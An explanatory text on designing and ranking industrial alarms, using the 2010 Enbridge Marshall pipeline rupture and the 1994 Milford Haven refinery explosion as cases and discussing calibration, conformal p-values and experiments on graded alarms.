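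Buchholz and colleagues argue that wrong cases will not take over the memory, because AURA stores only diagnoses the operator has confirmed and no single entry can dominate the search. These safeguards protect against an occasional mistake by the software or the operator, but less well when several people make the same mistake, as they did in an oil pipeline's control room in 2010.

### The Marshall pipeline rupture

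Operators in a control room in Edmonton, Canada, ran Enbridge's Line 6B, a pipeline that carried crude oil across Michigan. It ruptured in a wetland at Marshall on 25 July 2010, and they did not find out for more than 17 hours. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), about 843,000 gallons escaped, and operators pumped 81% of that into the broken pipe during two attempts to restart it. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

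The leak detector compared measured flow and pressure with a model's predictions. If too much oil was unaccounted for, it raised an alarm labelled "5-minute", "20-minute" or "2-hour", with the shortest time indicating the largest leak. The label indicated size but not cause, so operators relied on a specialist analyst to find the cause.

Column separation was a familiar explanation for such alarms among the analysts. If the pressure in a pipeline falls low enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid. This often happens on high ground, or when a line starts up or shuts down. Operators can close the gap by raising the pressure. The detector's results were unreliable when there was a gap, because its model was built for a pipe full of liquid.

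The pipe ruptured at 5:58 p.m. Eastern time, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once at the Marshall pumping station, and a 5-minute leak alarm followed by 6:03. Two minutes later, the analyst on duty attributed the leak alarm to column separation. The alarm then cleared by itself because the shutdown had stopped the flow. The operators stopped worrying about the low pressure at Marshall, which stayed at zero overnight.

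The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m. The leak alarms returned within minutes, and a different analyst also diagnosed column separation. A company rule required a shutdown if operators could not close the gap within 10 minutes. But a shift leader used a draft procedure that allowed more time, and estimated that filling the gap would take about 20 minutes. The line ran for about an hour, and by the end oil was entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour. The terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained or it was leaking.

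After the shutdown, the shift leader asked the analyst whether the alarm was valid. The analyst called it "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor on call said the cause was either a leak or column separation, and suggested trying again. The second restart began at 7:20 a.m. and lasted about half an hour. It produced more alarms, but the pressure just downstream of Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch, and the operator said that "something about this feels wrong."

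At 10:16 a.m., a shift leader asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought not, because nobody had phoned to report oil, and was content for the control room to restart the line. At 11:17, a gas utility worker phoned to report oil in a creek. The control room closed the valves on either side of the rupture a minute later.

In its own review of the control room, Canada's National Energy Board also found that staff had repeatedly misinterpreted the alarms and had not followed approved procedures. When another Enbridge pipeline broke in Minnesota in 1991, the control room made a similar mistake, blaming column separation and instrument error and continuing to pump for more than an hour. The 10-minute rule was a response to that accident.

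### What the type field should have shown

The analysts' diagnosis of column separation was probably correct but incomplete. A rupture also produces signs of column separation, because a large loss of oil lowers the pressure and leaves a gap. Since column separation was expected under both explanations, the label could not help anyone choose between them.

"False" was a worse label because it left out the uncertainty about whether there was a leak. If the software is unreliable, an alarm is weak evidence of a leak, but it is not evidence that there is no leak. Under Enbridge's flowchart, the analysts were supposed to report that the software showed column separation and was unreliable, and to leave the decision to the operator. The flowchart did not use the terms "valid" and "false".

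Experience made column separation a plausible diagnosis. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, pipeline safety expert Kuprewicz estimated that 99 of 100 such alarms are false. One of the Enbridge analysts told the NTSB that column separation accounted for three of the five calls in a typical shift. A classifier trained on those calls would probably have made the same diagnosis. But the records for Line 6B showed only three leak alarms attributed to column separation, all since July 2009 and none near Marshall. According to the industry guidance that the NTSB cites, past causes can be a useful guide, but staff should evaluate every alarm individually.

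By the end of the first restart, a better type field could have shown the following:

| Candidate | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture or large leak | Sudden loss of pressure the evening before; almost no pressure despite an hour of pumping; most of the oil missing | No report of oil had reached the control room |
| Column separation without a leak | Common during restarts; some oil had drained out at delivery points | Fairly flat ground; no earlier case near Marshall; the gap did not fill in the estimated time |
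| Error in the instruments or the model | Nobody had told the software about closed valves at another station | Pressure readings and delivered volumes both indicated missing oil |

The evidence against a leak was especially weak because nobody in the control room had asked anyone near Marshall. Residents had been phoning emergency services about a strong smell since the previous evening.

A list of candidates might not have been enough, because the operator and the supervisor had both mentioned a leak and still went ahead with the second restart. The NTSB found that Enbridge's procedures did not ensure that staff ruled out a leak first, even though a leak has far worse consequences than column separation. More broadly, it criticized training, teamwork and a habit of exceeding the 10-minute limit, none of which a display can fix. But a type field can mark the candidate that the supervisor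 must rule out before taking any action that would make that problem worse.

The field should also suggest a safe way to tell the candidates apart. The control room pumped more oil to see whether the pressure recovered. This test could distinguish a harmless gap from a leak, but if there was a leak, more oil would spill. Sending someone to look would have distinguished the two without adding any oil.

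### Three candidates for the pump

For the cooling-water pump, checking the outlet pressure is safe and can distinguish between the main candidate explanations. The gauge sits between the pump and the valve that regulates the flow, and the pump's speed has not changed.

If the flow reading is 12% low because the meter is faulty, the real flow and the pressure are normal. If the valve is closing because the plant needs less cooling, the pump is pushing against a narrower opening and the pressure rises. If the pump is worn or its intake is blocked, the pressure falls. In a closed circuit, where the pump works mainly against friction, pressure varies roughly with the square of the flow, so if either of these pump problems cut the flow by 12%, the pressure would fall by about 23% (0.88² ≈ 0.77).

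| Candidate | Share of similar past alarms | Outlet pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the pump or its intake (**rule out first**) | 1 in 12 | About 23% lower |
| Faulty flow meter | 6 in 12 | Normal |
| Valve closing because the plant needs less cooling | 4 in 12 | Higher |
| Unknown | 1 in 12 | May fit none of these |

Higher pressure would also fit a valve closing by mistake, so the supervisor would need to check whether the controller or a colleague had ordered it to close. The pressure gauge may be faulty too. The motor current is a second check, because in most pumps of this kind it falls when the actual flow falls.

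Speeding up the pump to see whether the flow recovers would be a poor test. If the intake is blocked, a higher speed can make vapour bubbles form inside the pump and damage it.

The type entry in the record changes from "gradual fall" to "gradual fall in measured flow; rule out a fault in the pump or intake; faulty flow meter more likely; check outlet pressure". The full list of candidates replaces the earlier list of possible causes and stays visible beside the type entry.

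## Severity, impact and priority

Checking the outlet pressure takes time, so when several alarms are waiting, the supervisor must decide which one to check first. A list sorted by anomaly score may put the wrong alarm at the top.

The pump's record has separate fields for severity (how bad the condition is in itself) and impact (what effects it would have if real). Priority depends on the impact and the time left to act.

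### What the score leaves out

Suppose two pumps have each lost 12% of their flow. One normally runs steadily, with a standard deviation in flow of 0.5%. The other serves a process that keeps changing, and its standard deviation is 5%. A detector that counts standard deviations would give the steady pump a score of 24 and the variable pump a score of 2.4, although both have lost the same share of their flow.

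A severity scale must be based on what the equipment can tolerate. The cooling-water plant shuts down when the flow is 20% below the expected value, so a 12% loss is 60% of the way to a shutdown. If the engineers call the first third of that range minor, the middle third moderate and the rest severe, this loss is moderate now and, at the current rate of decline, will be severe in ten minutes.

An anomaly score may fall while the condition gets worse. Some detectors keep refitting their model of normal to recent data, so a slow decline becomes part of "normal".

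Severity does not determine impact either. A 12% loss of flow is equally severe in a pump that cools the production equipment and in one that cools an empty office, but only the first could stop the plant.

### From consequence and time to a priority

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have had to rank alarms for decades, and three documents guide how they do it:

- ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, comes from the International Society of Automation.
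- IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), known as IEC 62682, is the second edition of the international standard.
- EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, is the fourth edition of a guide by an association of equipment users.

The ISA and IEC standards and the EEMUA guide have much in common. The first IEC standard followed ISA's 2009 edition, and ISA then used the IEC text as the starting point for its 2016 edition. EEMUA describes both standards as aligned with its guide. ISA has announced plans for another revision. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the 2015 European version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice.

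According to IEC, the primary function of an alarm system is to notify operators of abnormal conditions or equipment malfunctions and to support their response. An anomaly that needs no operator response therefore should not raise an alarm, and EEMUA treats alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms. If the detector finds that a pump is wearing out over several months, it can notify the maintenance planners instead.

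A team of operators and engineers usually sets the priority of each alarm in advance, as part of a review called alarm rationalisation. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. **Grade the consequence if nobody acts.** The team considers harm to people, damage to the surroundings and financial loss separately, and takes the worst grade.
2. **Grade the time available.** This runs from the alarm to the last moment at which a response would still work, which comes before the harm itself. If the plant will shut down in 60 minutes and the standby pump needs 5 minutes to restore the flow, the supervisor has 55 minutes.
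3. **Read the priority from a matrix.**

The matrix below is invented. "Minor" means a loss under 10,000 dollars and no injury. "Serious" means a loss from 10,000 to 100,000 dollars or a slight injury. "Major" means a larger loss or a grave injury.

| Consequence | Under 15 minutes to act | 15 minutes to 2 hours | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Low | Low | No alarm |
| Serious | High | Medium | Low |
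| Major | High | High | Medium |

If an unplanned shutdown costs 240,000 dollars, the pump's alarm has a major consequence. With 55 minutes to act, its priority is high.

This procedure works best for an alarm with one meaning, such as a switch that closes when a tank is nearly full. The team can assume the alarm is true and ask what would follow. A detector's alarm could have any of several causes, with very different consequences. A failing pump or intake may shut down the plant, while a faulty flow meter only needs repair.

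Grading an alarm by its worst candidate explanation keeps the danger visible, but it gives almost every alarm on a critical system a high priority. If alarms were graded by their most likely explanation instead, the pump's alarm would be ranked as a faulty meter, and the leak alarms at Marshall would have been ranked as a harmless gap in the oil. The ranking therefore also needs to account for how likely each outcome is.

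### Two anomalies in the wrong order

Suppose the supervisor has two alarms. For each, the detector's history gives an estimated probability that the condition is real, and engineers have estimated the loss if it is real and nobody acts.

| | Anomaly A | Anomaly B |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | High | Low |
| Probability that it is real | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Loss if it is real (dollars) | 10,000 | 500,000 |
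| Expected loss (dollars) | 8,000 | 150,000 |

The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss. Sorting by score or by probability wrongly puts A first, because the expected loss from ignoring B is almost nineteen times as large.

This conclusion does not depend on accurate estimates. B would still rank higher unless its probability was below 1.6%, because 1.6% of 500,000 is 8,000, which is A's expected loss. Even if A were certain to be real, its expected loss would be only 10,000. Losses in a plant can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, while the probabilities of the alarms on one screen often differ much less, so a rough estimate of impact may improve the ranking more than a better score.

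Expected loss is an imperfect guide to priority. It measures the loss if nobody acts, but the supervisor should care about how much of that loss acting can prevent. If the damage from B has already occurred, or stopping it requires a part that arrives next week, the supervisor should turn to A. Expected loss also treats a 30% chance of losing 500,000 as equal to a certain loss of 150,000, though many companies would pay more than 150,000 to avoid that risk. Few would be willing to put a price on an injury to include it in the calculation.

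Time can change the order again. Suppose the supervisor can handle only one anomaly at a time, and A takes 3 minutes to fix and must be fixed within 5 minutes.

| Time for B | If the supervisor starts with A | If the supervisor starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 20 minutes; must be fixed within 90 | Fixes both | Fixes B but misses A: expected loss 8,000 |
| Takes 8 minutes; must be fixed within 10 | Fixes A but misses B: expected loss 150,000 | Fixes B but misses A: expected loss 8,000 |

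When one of two alarms is more urgent but matters less, the supervisor should handle it first if there is time for both. If there is time for only one, the supervisor should choose the alarm with the greater expected loss. The alarm list needs to display the time margin beside each alarm so that the supervisor can tell which case applies.

The matrix would not have helped here, because it gives A and B high priority in both situations. Subtracting the time each fix takes leaves 2 minutes to act on A, which is serious, and either 70 or 2 minutes to act on B, which is major. A matrix is quick to read because it has few grades, but a loss of 100,001 dollars gets the same grade as a loss of 10 million.

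One possible remedy is to factor the probability of a fault into the priority. But if the screen also shows the detector's confidence, the supervisor may discount a doubtful alarm twice, once for its low priority and again for its low confidence. Combining the two can also give the same priority to a probable minor fault, which needs a routine repair, and an improbable major one, which needs a quick check. A better arrangement is to set the priority by impact and time, show the confidence separately, and use the expected loss only to order alarms with the same priority.

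### When the impact changes

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, argues that a large deviation in a subsystem the mission does not need can matter far less than a small drift in one it depends on. It proposes ranking alerts by both the strength of the signal and how much the mission needs the affected function at that moment. The dangerous combination is a weak signal in an important system, because a list sorted by score would put it near the bottom. Such an alert should get a second look before anyone dismisses it.

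The article is an opinion piece and presents no data. It claims that almost every fielded system ranks alerts by anomaly score, but the usual procedure in the process industries ignores the score. Its main example is the destroyer USS *John S McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Steering control had moved to another station on the bridge without the helmsman realising, and the crew responded to a steering failure that did not exist. The system had the correct information about which station was in control, but the crew never absorbed it. The collision is good evidence for displaying the mode of control clearly, but weaker evidence about ranking, because a list ordered by score was not the reason the crew missed the information.

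Checking every weak signal in an important system could also be expensive. Suppose that looking at an alert costs 100 dollars of the supervisor's time and a real fault would cost 500,000 dollars. By expected loss alone, the alert is worth checking if the chance of a fault exceeds 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. But nearly all alerts close to that threshold would be false, and a supervisor who received many of them would soon stop looking. Designers could put such signals on a watch list that raises an alarm only if a signal persists or a related measurement changes.

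The Cove acknowledges that impact also changes, which is a harder problem. A degraded sensor may be irrelevant while a ship is in transit and critical in the final phase of an engagement. A communications path that has a backup in one configuration may be the only path in another. If designers set each subsystem's impact in advance, the ranking will be right only in the phase they had in mind.

The same is true of the cooling-water pump. The priorities below come from the matrix, assuming the supervisor has 55 minutes in each phase.

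| Phase of operation | Result of losing the cooling | Consequence | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full production | The whole plant shuts down | Major | High |
| Reduced production | One unit stops and the others continue | Serious | Medium |
| Planned outage | No running equipment needs the cooling | Minor | Low |

The software needs the plant's current phase to rank alarms. It can read the phase from the plant's signals or ask the supervisor, but a mistake would distort the ranking of every alarm. The screen should therefore show the assumed phase at the top of the alarm list, where the supervisor can correct it.

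The model of impact may also be wrong within a phase. For example, someone may have connected a new compressor to the cooling water without updating the list of equipment that depends on the pump. The Cove recommends that operators and engineers who know the equipment set the impact of each subsystem, instead of letting a trained model infer it silently. Each alert should show why it received its ranking, and the operator should be able to override the ranking when its assumptions do not fit. The article also cites the US Government Accountability Office's framework for accountable AI to support checking whether the scheme directs attention well.

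This is sound advice for one alarm at a time, but during a flood of alarms nobody will have time to read the basis of each ranking. The supervisor should therefore confirm the main assumptions beforehand, for example at the start of a shift or when production changes. Overrides can also be mistaken. At Marshall, the analysts effectively lowered the priority of a true leak alarm by calling it false. The software can limit the damage by keeping the original priority visible, prompting for a short reason and ending the override when the phase changes. If supervisors keep overriding the same ranking, the engineers should review the impact model.

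### How many alarms one person can handle

Ranking alarms well does not help much if there are too many of them. A common target, from earlier editions of the ISA standard and EEMUA's guide, is an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day. The same convention treats about twice that rate as the most an operator can manage, and more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. The usual target for priorities is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high, because operators cannot use a "high" label to decide what needs attention first if most alarms have it.

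The anomaly detector in the earlier example flagged about 109 of 10,000 one-minute windows, or nearly 16 a day. If each flagged window raises a separate alarm, nine or ten such detectors would use up the whole day's allowance of 150 alarms, and about eleven out of twelve of those alarms would be false.

Average rates also don't show what happens in an emergency, when one fault can set off hundreds of alarms. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A control valve had closed, but the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in the equipment behind it. The liquid eventually overfilled a drum on the way to the flare, the stack where a refinery burns waste gas. About five hours after the trouble began, a pipe from the drum broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded, injuring 26 people.

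According to the official investigation, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The alarm system gave 87% of its alarms high priority, although many were only for information. If the same share applied to those 275, about 240 were high priority, so showing only those would have shortened the list slightly.

The alarms were only one cause. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Someone had also modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences, and such a change can make a model of impact wrong.

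The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes that plants should have no more alarms than the operator can effectively monitor, and should document the responses that alarms require. It also recommends critical high-level alarms on flare drums, so that operators remove the liquid before a drum overfills. A plant may therefore need to add a critical alarm while removing many others.

Better priorities alone would not have solved the problem. If only 5% of the 275 alarms had been high priority, the operators would still have received about 14 of those in 11 minutes, more than one a minute.

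### A test of prioritisation

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested whether prioritising alarms helps people control a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 participants, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed the data from 87. The participants worked in four groups:

| Group | Alarm prioritisation | Procedures | AI decision support |
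|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Each participant faced three failures. In the easiest, an automatic pressure controller failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into a tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The hardest began with a failed temperature controller and produced a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes it would take a colleague in the field to repair the cooling.

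The comparison between groups 1 and 2 isolates the effect of prioritisation. In the easiest scenario, the group with prioritisation set off fewer alarms and acknowledged more of them, but the groups did not differ in errors. In the second scenario, none of the measures differed significantly. During the flood, the group with prioritisation made significantly fewer errors (*p* = 0.034), where an error meant the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm. This group also kept the plant stable for longer and acknowledged and silenced more alarms.

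Two of the study's measures are easy to misread. In the flood scenario, "response time" means how long the participant kept the temperature under control, so the longer time with prioritisation is a better result. Amazu and colleagues also report higher "accuracy" without prioritisation, but they define accuracy as the squared difference from the setting in the procedure, so a higher value should mean a worse setting.

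To estimate each group's chance of success, they fitted two statistical models. One was a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of several variables depend on one another. The other was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability. The estimates for the flood scenario were:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
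| Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Prioritisation appears to help in both models, but the estimated gain is 30 percentage points in one and 7 in the other. The models also give conflicting results for on-screen procedures and AI support. The logistic regression has a single coefficient for the group number, so each step from group 1 to group 4 must change the odds of an error in the same direction. This makes it poorly suited to detecting whether one of the added tools worsens performance. The Bayesian network can detect this, and Amazu and colleagues conclude from it that prioritisation with paper procedures may work best in complex situations. But the direct comparisons of error rates during the flood showed no significant difference between groups 2 and 3 or between groups 3 and 4.

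The evidence for prioritisation itself is moderate at best. Each group had only about 22 people, and the comparison of groups 1 and 2 involved 31 tests, one or two of which would probably reach significance by chance. The paper also describes the intervention both as prioritising alarms and as filtering out non-critical ones. The plant set off about the same number of alarms for both groups during the flood, but if the screen hid some of them from group 2, the benefit may have come from a shorter list rather than the priority labels.

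The number of alarms was the strongest predictor of error in the Bayesian network. This does not show that the alarms caused the errors, because a participant who loses control of the temperature will also set off more alarms.

### Grouping and suppressing alarms

Many of the alarms in a flood have the same cause, so the software can group them. If the cooling-water pump stopped, the supervisor might receive alarms for low flow, low pressure, rising temperatures in a dozen machines and the shutdown of several of them. The software could combine these into one entry, such as "Cooling-water pump stopped: 18 related alarms".

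Engineers can build the groups from a diagram of how the equipment is connected, so that an alarm on the pump is grouped with later alarms on the machines it cools. Software can also group alarms that have often occurred together, which takes less work but may combine alarms that coincided by chance. A simpler aid is to mark the first alarm. It often points to the cause, although a sensitive temperature sensor may raise an alarm before a less sensitive flow meter does.

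Grouping alarms may hide a second fault. If one machine is overheating because its own oil pump has failed, its alarm will look like another result of the lost cooling water. The supervisor might restore the cooling and assume that the machine will recover. To reduce this risk, the group should have the priority of its most important alarm, and the supervisor should be able to open the group and see every alarm. Alarms that the common cause doesn't explain should stay outside the group. The software should also flag any alarm in the group that remains after the supervisor has fixed the supposed cause.

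Suppression goes further and keeps an alarm off the list of active alarms. An operator may shelve an alarm for a limited time, for example while a technician repairs the sensor. Engineers can also write rules that suppress an alarm when it has no meaning, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has deliberately switched off.

Such rules are only as reliable as the signals they use. Suppose a rule hides the main pump's low-flow alarm whenever the standby pump is running. If a faulty signal shows the standby pump running when it is not, the plant could lose its cooling without an alarm. The same kind of fault occurred at Milford Haven, where the control system showed a closed valve as open. A safer rule would check the flow in the shared cooling pipe before hiding the alarm.

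Suppression also makes silence less informative, because a shelved alarm is silent whether there is a fault or not. Suppression may raise the PPV by removing false alarms, but lower the NPV if it also removes true ones. The main risk is that people forget an alarm is suppressed. A shelved alarm should return automatically after a set time, and the next shift should see a list of everything suppressed and why. EEMUA gives guidance on displaying shelved and suppressed alarms, and on the full alarm list.

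### Making the priority visible

The highest-priority alarms should have the most noticeable signals. For example, a high-priority alarm might have a distinctive sound and a red marker, a medium one a quieter sound and a yellow marker, and a low one only an entry in the list. Each marker also needs a different shape or a letter, because some supervisors cannot distinguish the colours. Red should not appear elsewhere on the screen for ordinary states such as "pump stopped", or it will lose its value as a warning.

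If an alarm's brightness depends on its anomaly score, the screen will draw attention to the steadiest measurements, since these produce the highest scores when they change. A strong signal based on a wrong priority is also harmful, because it distracts the supervisor from something more important. The reason for a high priority should therefore be short enough to show beside it.

For the cooling-water pump, the entries now read as follows:

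| Field | When shown | Entry for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | On request | Moderate: flow loss is 60% of the way to the shutdown limit |
| Impact | On request | Plant shutdown costing about 240,000 dollars, if the pump or its intake is failing |
| Priority | Always | High: possible plant shutdown, 55 minutes to act |
| Assumptions behind the priority | On request | Full production; standby pump available and able to restore the flow in 5 minutes |

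The supervisor can change the assumptions. If the standby pump is disassembled in the workshop, the priority remains high, but the supervisor must find another response, such as reducing the cooling load, and may need to begin it sooner.

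## Saying how sure the detector is

The pump's alarm has high priority because a real fault could shut down the plant. The supervisor also needs the confidence entry, "about 1 in 12 such alarms has been real", to decide whether to respond at once or check first. The detector outputs only a score of 7.3, which measures distance from its model of normal, so someone has to convert that score into a probability.

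### From a score to a probability

Engineers call this conversion "calibration". They fit it to past cases whose cause they know, so that alarms given a 10% chance of being real are real about 10% of the time.

The simplest method is to count. Suppose the plant has investigated 120 alarms from the pump's detector.

| Score | Alarms | Faults in the pump or its intake | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 | 70 | 2 | 3% |
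| 6 to 8 | 36 | 3 | 8% |
| Over 8 | 14 | 5 | 36% |

A score of 7.3 belongs in the middle row, where 3 of 36 alarms, or 1 in 12, were real.

With this table, the probability jumps from 8% to 36% as the score passes 8, which is unrealistic. Engineers can fit a smooth curve instead, often the logistic function:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × score)))

With *a* = −6 and *b* = 0.5, the curve gives about 9% at a score of 7.3 and 27% at a score of 10. It has only two numbers to estimate, so it can be fitted to fairly few cases, but its probabilities will be misleading if the true relationship has a different shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises, and usually needs more data.

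Whichever method they use, the engineers should test it on alarms they did not use for fitting. They should also check that the probabilities differ enough to be useful. A detector that gave all 120 alarms a probability of 1 in 12 would be calibrated but would not help the supervisor tell them apart.

### Few faults, few labels and changing conditions

Three real faults are too few to estimate a probability precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 36 runs from about 2% to 22%. Narrowing it would take more investigated alarms, not more recordings of healthy operation.

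The labels may also be wrong or missing. In the pump's history, 3 of these 36 alarms were never explained. If all three were real faults that cleared by themselves, the share of real faults would be 6 of 36, or 1 in 6. If supervisors dismissed some alarms without investigating, those alarms have no label, and the labeled ones may not be typical. Missed faults are harder to count, since people rarely investigate when there is no alarm.

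Even a good estimate goes out of date. Half of the pump's similar alarms came from a faulty flow meter. If technicians replace the meter and those alarms stop, 3 of the remaining 18 are real. The probability that an alarm is real then doubles to 1 in 6, even though neither the pump nor the detector has changed.

When only the base rate of faults changes, engineers can correct the probability without new labels. They convert it to odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability, and use

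new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

This works only if faulty and healthy windows score as they did before. In a heatwave, healthy windows may score higher, and the engineers must then recalibrate.

### Conformal p-values

Plants with hardly any labelled faults can use a conformal p-value, which requires only healthy data. The engineers set aside *n* healthy windows that they did not use to build the model of normal, and compute their scores. For each new window,

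*p* = (1 + number of healthy windows that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If 3 of 1,999 healthy windows score 7.3 or more, the pump's p-value is 4/2,000, or 0.002. A new healthy window recorded under the same conditions is equally likely to take any rank among the 2,000, so its chance of a p-value of 0.002 or less is at most 0.2%. This holds for any scoring method, so p-values, unlike scores, mean the same thing across detectors.

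A p-value of 0.002 means that about 0.2% of healthy windows would have a p-value that low, not that a fault is 99.8% certain. In a week of 10,000 one-minute windows, that is about 20 healthy ones. Even if all 10 faulty windows in the earlier example also had p-values that low, only a third of the windows with p-values that low would contain a fault. To work out the chance of a fault, the supervisor also needs the base rate and the detector's hit rate. The p-value doesn't show the cause or size of the problem.

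With *n* healthy windows, no p-value can be below 1/(*n* + 1). In the earlier example, the false-alarm rate had to be as low as about 0.09% for an alarm to be as likely true as false, and setting a threshold that strict would take more than 1,100 healthy windows. A plant records that many in under a day, but they cover only that day's weather and load, and neighbouring windows are so alike that they add little information. If healthy operation later changes, the p-values will be too small and there will be more false alarms. If the "healthy" data contain an unnoticed fault, the p-values for similar faults will be too large and those faults will look normal.

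### Alarms with several grades

A likelihood alarm uses several thresholds on the score instead of one to sort its alerts into a few grades, each standing for a different chance that the event is real. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed such alarms in 1988. Later researchers hoped they would reduce the cry-wolf effect, because a false "warning" may seem a smaller error than a false "alarm".

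Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared binary and graded advice in a simulated subway checkpoint. Graduate students looked at X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained a forbidden item such as a knife. An automated aid rated each image, either as "Danger" or "Safe", or in four grades. The table below gives the expected results for 100 images when the aid is right 80% of the time. The last column applies the odds formula to a checkpoint where 1% of bags contain a forbidden item.

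| Alarm | Message | Images | With a forbidden item | Share | Share if 1% of bags contain one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Danger | 38 | 24 | 63% | 4% |
| Binary | Safe | 62 | 6 | 10% | 0.3% |
| Graded | Danger | 22 | 17 | 77% | 7% |
| Graded | Warning | 16 | 7 | 44% | 2% |
| Graded | Possible safe | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Graded | Safe | 42 | 2 | 5% | 0.1% |

The graded alarm divides the 38 "Danger" images into 22 clearer and 16 doubtful ones, and the 62 "Safe" images into 42 clearer and 20 doubtful ones. It does not detect any more items, but a screener who is short of time could concentrate on the 36 doubtful images.

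The labels don't fully show how likely a bag is to contain a forbidden item. Of the bags labelled "possible safe", 20% contain one, compared with 30% of all bags. "Danger" is right in 63% of cases in one format and 77% in the other, although Zhou describes its meaning as the same in both. If only 1% of bags contained a forbidden item, which is more realistic, even the strongest warning would be wrong more than 90% of the time.

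### Experiments in which grades helped

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, gave 44 master's students two tasks in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals, and they decided whether to repair containers that an alarm system had checked. They had five seconds for each decision about a container and no other data to go on. Each of three groups used a different system. All three systems raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, about 29 of them true, but graded them differently. (The green "ok" signal counts as one of the stages.)

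| System | Alert | Number | Share that were true | Number that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Yellow warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with the binary alarm, and fewer still with four. They improved because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers, and they did no better at the ordering task.

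An earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, which Wiczorek and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. Participants responded to about 70% of alarms from a binary system, but to 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings from a three-stage system. They ignored more alerts overall with the three-stage system, but mostly the ones that were probably false.

The advantage of the fourth stage is puzzling, because a perfectly rational participant would have done just as well with three. Students lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a needless repair, so the best policy was to repair only when an alert was more likely true than false. On the published figures, this policy leads to about 29 errors with the binary alarm and about 17 with either graded system. The fourth stage probably helped by discouraging the common mistake of making repairs when a warning was more likely false.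 Students with three stages repaired 12 of the 52 containers with a yellow warning, even though most such warnings were false.

In a real plant, a missed fault is usually worse than a needless response, so the fourth stage could also be useful there. If a miss were twice as bad, an alert would be worth acting on whenever the probability of a fault exceeded one third. That would be true of the amber warnings but not the yellow ones, and the three-stage system would combine both into one warning that wasn't worth acting on.

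Another explanation, from Wiczorek and colleagues, is that the students reduced the four stages to two by treating yellow as green and amber as red. If so, a binary alarm with a higher threshold should work just as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by comparing three-stage and four-stage systems with two binary alarms, one with a low threshold and one with a high threshold. Only the four-stage system and the high-threshold alarm helped people tell true alerts from false ones better than the low-threshold alarm did. Although the high-threshold alarm itself missed more events than the other systems, people using it missed the fewest, possibly because they took its alarms more seriously.

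Zirk and colleagues therefore recommend strict binary alarms for people who have several tasks, and four-stage alarms as a compromise when designers won't accept more missed events. Designers might refuse in a case like the pump's, where raising the threshold from 5 to 8 would cut the 120 alarms to 14 but miss 5 of the 10 real faults. However seriously supervisors took the remaining alarms, they could catch those 5 faults only by also watching the pump's gauges.

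### Experiments in which they did not

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found no general benefit from adding a third alert level. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while monitoring a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within 3 miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. The binary system gave a red signal or a spoken "conflict". The three-level system added an amber signal, or the word "traffic", for aircraft that would pass 3 or 4 miles away.

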